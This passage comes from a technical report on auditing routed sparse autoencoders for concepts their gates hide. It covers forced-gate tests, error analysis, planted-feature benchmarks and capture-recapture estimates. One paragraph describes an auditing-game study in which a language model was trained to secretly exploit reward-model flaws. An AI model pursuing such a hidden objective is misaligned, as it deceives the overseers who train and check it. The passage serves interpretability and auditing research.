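|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 900 | 540 | 860 | 320 | 40 |
| Chess notation | 900 | 540 | 560 | 20 | 340 |
| Basque | 400 | 540 | 860 | 320 | −460 |

For chess notation, the dictionary accounts for nearly all of the loss, but the router may still be the underlying cause. If the two SAEs differ only in the router, routing during training may have kept a good latent from forming, for example by spreading the concept's examples over many experts. Forcing the gate open shows whether the latent exists after training, but it can't explain why a latent is missing.

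The negative number for Basque means that the gated SAE has the better dictionary. It detects more Basque than the SAE without a router, as the second view predicts, but its gate still hides 320 tokens that the SAE could have detected, as the first view predicts. An auditor who compared only the first two columns would see the benefit but not these hidden tokens.

The way to force a gate open depends on the SAE's design. In a Switch SAE, the auditor can run every expert on the activation and keep the k highest-scoring latents overall. But training doesn't make the experts' scores comparable, so an expert whose scores are generally high could take most of the k places. Keeping k latents from each expert avoids this but produces more false alarms. It makes sense to report both versions, each with a count of false alarms on tokens that lack the concept.

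RouteSAE needs a separate reading of each layer:

zᵢ = TopK(E(q·xᵢ − b)) for i = 3, 4, …, 11

Here xᵢ is the activation at layer i, E and b are the trained encoder matrix and offset, and q is a typical winning probability from training. The concept counts as detected if its latent is active in any zᵢ. Using each layer's own probability instead of q would distort the test. If the winning layer had a probability of 0.6 and layer 9 had 0.05, layer 9's activation would enter at a twelfth of the usual scale, which alone could make a latent inactive. Checking nine readings instead of one also makes a false detection more likely.

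An auditor can force the gate in a hierarchical SAE by evaluating child latents whose parents are inactive. This isn't possible with NR-SAE, because an expert that Gemma didn't run has no output to read.

Two controls make the results easier to interpret. The first replaces the trained router's choices with random ones while keeping the dictionary. If only one of 16 experts has the latent for legal language, random choices should detect about 54 tokens (a sixteenth of 860). The trained router's 540 would then be ten times better than chance, even though it hides 320 tokens. If random choices also detected about 540, the trained router would be no better than chance for this concept. RouteSAE's random baseline differs from this control because Shi and colleagues used random routing during training too.

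The other control, for routers that choose between layers, is an SAE trained on every layer the router can choose. It is needed because RouteSAE's dictionary may do badly at layer 10 only because the router rarely chose that layer during training. If RouteSAE detects the concept on 550 tokens with its gate forced open and the all-layer SAE detects it on 900, then RouteSAE's dictionary failed to learn a concept that can be learned from those layers.

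Forcing the gate can also lose tokens, because the newly opened latents compete for the same k places. The net gain of 320 tokens might be 350 recovered and 30 lost. With 1,000 independent tokens, the 95% margin of error on the net gain would be about 3 percentage points. The published evaluations of RouteSAE, the Switch SAE and Scale SAE don't appear to include a forced-gate test.

### Traces in the reconstruction error

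A concept that nobody has listed can still leave a trace in the error, e = x − x̂. Suppose an SAE never reconstructs a feature with direction d, where d has length 1 and is at right angles to every other feature. The feature's contribution to the error is

e = (d·x)d

which is a linear function of the activation x. An auditor can therefore look for consistently missing directions by fitting a matrix that predicts the error from the activation.

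Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance that SAEs leave unexplained. They fitted the matrices on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The predictions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. Predictions of only the size of the error explained 70% to 95% of the variance in size.

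One way to check whether the predictable part of an SAE's error contains unlearned features is to train one new SAE on that part and another on the rest of the error. In one such test, the first SAE left 54% of the variance in its part unexplained and the second left 59%, and the first SAE's latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both results suggest that the predictable part contains more missing features, but the gaps are modest, and even the first SAE left over half the variance unexplained.

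These SAEs had no router, and a router changes what the auditor should look for. Suppose expert 3 reconstructs a feature, expert 9 doesn't, and each receives half of the feature's tokens. A single matrix for all tokens can at best predict half of the feature's contribution on each one, which accounts for half of the squared error. A separate matrix for each expert would account for all of it. If splitting tokens by expert makes the error much more predictable, and random splits of the same size don't, the missing directions probably depend on which expert the router selects.

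This method can't find the concepts RouteSAE misses at the layers it skips, because RouteSAE's reconstruction error covers only the layer it reads. To find those concepts, the auditor would have to predict each skipped layer's activation from the SAE's output, then examine the difference between the predicted and actual activations.

Once the error looks structured, an auditor can search it for missing concepts. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) freezes an existing SAE and trains a second one on its errors in a chosen subject. The second SAE's latents are candidates for the missing concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) instead inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Latents that improve the reconstruction carry information the smaller SAE lacked, while others can only replace latents that already encode similar information.

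A candidate found this way may have been missed for reasons other than the gate. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with general-purpose SAEs of the same size. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percentage points more of the variance and had latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. Neither kind of SAE had a router, so something else must explain the general SAEs' worse results, most likely that their dictionaries were devoted to more common material. An auditor should run the same error analysis on an SAE without a router and look for concepts that only the gated SAE misses.

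Some missing concepts may never appear separately in the error. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) worked out which concepts an ideal dictionary with a strength penalty can leave unreconstructed. It can leave out a concept that varies widely even when each latent is inactive. But if "labrador" occurs only when "dog" does, and the dictionary has a latent for "dog", the best solution mixes some of the labrador direction into that latent. The error then lacks part of the labrador direction, and the dictionary has no latent for labradors, so labelled examples would reveal the gap more reliably than the error would.

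An auditor who tests a gated SAE on text unlike its training data could mistake a poor fit between the dictionary and the text for hiding by the gate. Dorrell applied SAEs trained on web pages to computer code and found errors that a dictionary suited to code could have captured. The clearest cases involved latents that responded to whitespace in code but to formatting or byte-level information in web pages.

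### Planting the features in advance

Artificial data avoids much of this uncertainty because the researcher knows every feature and when it's active. SynthSAEBench stores its 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per example. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, where a child feature can be active only when its parent is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents because real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features.

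On this benchmark, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one after another, explained the most variance but recovered the planted features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance while their recovery got worse. They had learned to use accidental overlaps between feature directions to improve reconstruction.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more extreme gap in SAEs without routers. With 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions, three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test, so the task was possible.

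To measure coverage, an auditor also has to start from the features and look for a latent that matches each one. The F1 of 0.88 on SynthSAEBench is an average over latents, each scored on the feature it matches best, so a feature with no latent doesn't lower it. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least 12,288 features must lack a latent of their own. Vafaii and colleagues scored each feature, using dictionaries with as many latents as features. One of their SAEs reached an average F1 of 0.95 on the least frequent quarter of features.

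That result is encouraging, but even the rarest features in SynthSAEBench are fairly common, appearing in about one in 2,000 examples. In a training run of 200 million examples, such a feature appears about 100,000 times, while a one-in-100,000 concept appears only about 1,000 times in RouteSAE's training data. To test the claim that gates hide rare concepts, the auditor would need to extend the benchmark to much lower frequencies.

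An auditor could quickly test a router over dictionaries on SynthSAEBench. Training an ordinary SAE on the benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end processor, so ten seeds with a router and ten without might take a working day. The auditor could then list the planted features that are missing from nearly every run with a router but from few of the others. Testing a router over layers would take more work, because each example in the benchmark has only one activation vector. Tests with planted features also can't show how often hiding occurs in a real model, where the features may be curved or follow patterns that nobody thought to plant.

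### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a real language model to have a hidden property, and other teams try to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model about flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. Three of the four teams that investigated the model uncovered its hidden objective. Their methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

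Games of this kind test whether SAEs can discover unknown concepts, which may be what they do best. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs can be powerful tools for this even if they are a poor choice for acting on known concepts. A probe needs labeled examples, so it can't replace an SAE in such a game until someone guesses which concept to label.

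If a team finds the secret in the model's training data, its success doesn't show whether the SAE works. A test of the gate should give some teams a gated SAE and others an ungated one, and keep their other tools the same. Both SAEs should be trained on the altered model's activations on text that includes examples that bring out the secret. Otherwise, an SAE might miss the secret only because it was absent from the SAE's training data.

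If teams succeeded 75% of the time with one SAE and 50% with the other, such a comparison would need about 58 games per SAE to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the game's secret as a labelled concept would be more efficient. The organisers know where the secret should appear, so they can run the forced-gate test on it after the teams finish.

### Estimating how many concepts remain unseen

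Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up again in a second catch. The same calculation could estimate how many concepts two dictionaries both miss. Suppose one dictionary has 800 concepts, another has 700, and 560 appear in both. The second dictionary found 560 of the first one's 800, or 70%. If it found 70% of all concepts, the total is

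N = (800 × 700) / 560 = 1,000

Together the dictionaries found 800 + 700 − 560 = 940 different concepts, so both missed about 60.

The calculation assumes that finding a concept in one dictionary doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. That assumption probably doesn't hold for SAEs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports that more frequent features reappear more reliably from run to run. Suppose a model has 800 easy concepts, each with a 95% chance of entering a dictionary, and 200 hard ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, each dictionary finds 800 concepts, and the two share 730. From these figures, an auditor would estimate that the model has about 877 concepts and that both dictionaries missed 7, when they actually missed 130.

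The error is worse when the gate hides the same concepts in every training run. If the original example had 300 more concepts that the gate always hid, neither dictionary would find them. The counts of 800, 700 and 560 wouldn't change, so the estimate would stay at 1,000 although the true total would be 1,300.

More runs wouldn't help. With several dictionaries, an auditor could use an estimator called Chao2, which *Richness Estimation and Completeness* describes as a lower bound on the number of species:

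unseen = ((m − 1) / m) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

Here m is the number of dictionaries, Q₁ is the number of concepts found in exactly one of them, and Q₂ is the number found in exactly two. If ten dictionaries give Q₁ = 40 and Q₂ = 20, the estimate is 36 unseen concepts. As the auditor adds runs of the same design, concepts found only once appear again, so Q₁ shrinks and the estimate approaches zero. Concepts that the gate always hides never enter either count, so retraining the same gate can't reveal them, and a low estimate could falsely reassure the auditor.

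Enlarging the dictionary may not reveal a concept the gate missed. Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs mostly had high reconstruction error on the same tokens. The auditor needs dictionaries with different weaknesses, such as one with a router and one without. But those differences can make the estimated number of concepts too high. If one dictionary's router mostly selects shallow layers and another's mostly selects deep ones, each dictionary might find 600 of 1,000 concepts, with only 200 in common. The capture-recapture formula would then estimate 600 × 600 / 200 = 1,800 concepts.

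Failing to recognise shared concepts also raises the estimate. If the auditor matched only 400 of the 560 shared concepts, the estimated total would rise from 1,000 to 1,400. This can happen even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, because their latents may not match. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all the activations lie along a single line, infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct them exactly, and two of these SAEs can have active directions with almost no similarity to each other.

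No capture-recapture estimate for SAEs appears to have been published, but research on random seeds provides the data needed for one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The capture-recapture formula would give a total of about 437,000 features, with some 214,000 missed by both SAEs. Those figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the study matched latents by direction. The study also found that the unshared latents were often interpretable, so a single run probably misses some real concepts.

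The reappearance rates that Gerasimov and colleagues measured come closest to a recapture rate, but the sharp split they found between stable and unstable latents makes the estimate too low. An auditor using the method should match latents by the tokens on which they fire instead of by their directions, and repeat the calculation separately for common and rare latents.

Schmitz and Rahmann also warn in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* that estimating from very small samples is difficult. Dividing the latents into narrow groups may therefore reduce one problem but make estimation harder by shrinking each sample.

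### How many examples a rare concept needs

The table shows how many labelled examples are needed to measure the share of a concept's tokens that an SAE detects with 95% confidence, assuming the share is about half. The last two columns show how much ordinary text would contain that many examples.

| Margin of error | Examples | Text needed at 1 in 10,000 tokens | Text needed at 1 in 100,000 tokens |
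|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 96 | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
| 5 percentage points | 385 | 4 million tokens | 39 million tokens |
| 3 percentage points | 1,067 | 11 million tokens | 107 million tokens |

A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear about 100 times in the 10 million tokens that Shi and colleagues set aside for evaluation. That is enough to estimate roughly how often RouteSAE detects the concept, but not to break that rate down by layer.

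An auditor needs fewer examples to show that an SAE never detects a concept. If the SAE misses all of 30 independent examples, its true detection rate is probably below 10%. If it misses all of 300, the rate is probably below 1%.

These figures assume that tokens are independent, but a router may send a whole legal document to the same expert. If each document supplies ten tokens and the correlation between results within a document is 0.3, 1,000 tokens provide only as much information as 270 independent ones. A hundred documents with one token each would therefore be better than ten documents with ten each. Searching for documents about the concept takes much less work than reading random text, but it could miss the unusual contexts where routing is worst, so a small random sample is a useful check.

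An auditor should measure false alarms on a separate sample of ordinary text. In a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a latent that fires on 90% of the positives and 0.1% of the negatives looks almost perfect. In ordinary text, if the concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the same latent would produce about 100 false alarms for every true example. Overall accuracy also hides such errors when a concept is rare. The probes on SynthSAEBench had an average accuracy of 0.9998 but an F1 of 0.974, because most features are absent from most examples.

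Testing whether misses are systematic also takes many concepts. If an SAE missed 30% of common concepts and 45% of rare ones, an auditor would need about 160 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The better SAEBench test has only 113 datasets in total, which is too few for this comparison. Comparing the same concepts with and without a router should take fewer concepts, because each one serves as its own control.

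With more training runs, fewer concepts will be missing from every run by chance. Suppose chance alone gives every concept a 30% probability of going missing in a run. Among 1,000 concepts, about 27 would be missing from every run if there were three runs, but only two or three if there were five. In practice some concepts are harder to find than others, so the auditor also has to check that an SAE without a router finds the concepts that the gated runs keep missing.

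### What the results should disclose

A coverage percentage means little without the list of concepts behind it, so the auditor should publish that list, explain how it was compiled, and give the number of examples and documents for each concept. For each gated SAE, the auditor should also report the counts for individual concepts with the gate working normally, forced open, and replaced by random choices, along with the same counts for an SAE without a router. Each count should come with its false alarms and the spread across training seeds. Router load statistics are worth adding, but they can't replace these counts.

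An auditor should fix the rules for choosing latents and thresholds before seeing the test results. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues set a useful example by disclosing that their preregistered measure had failed and freezing its replacement before scoring new families of concepts. They then repeated the analysis with 500 random groupings of concepts to check that the result depended on real families. An auditor could run a similar check by shuffling the router's choices among tokens.

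Their filters passed 75 of the 80 new families at layer 6 but only 41 at layer 11, so readers also need to know about exclusions. Suppose an auditor lists 200 concepts for a coverage test, the probe confirms 160 of them, and the SAE detects 120 of those. Coverage is 75% of the confirmed concepts and 60% of the original list. The first figure is the right measure of the SAE, but the auditor should also report the 40 unconfirmed concepts as untested, since the model may represent some of them in a form the probe couldn't detect.
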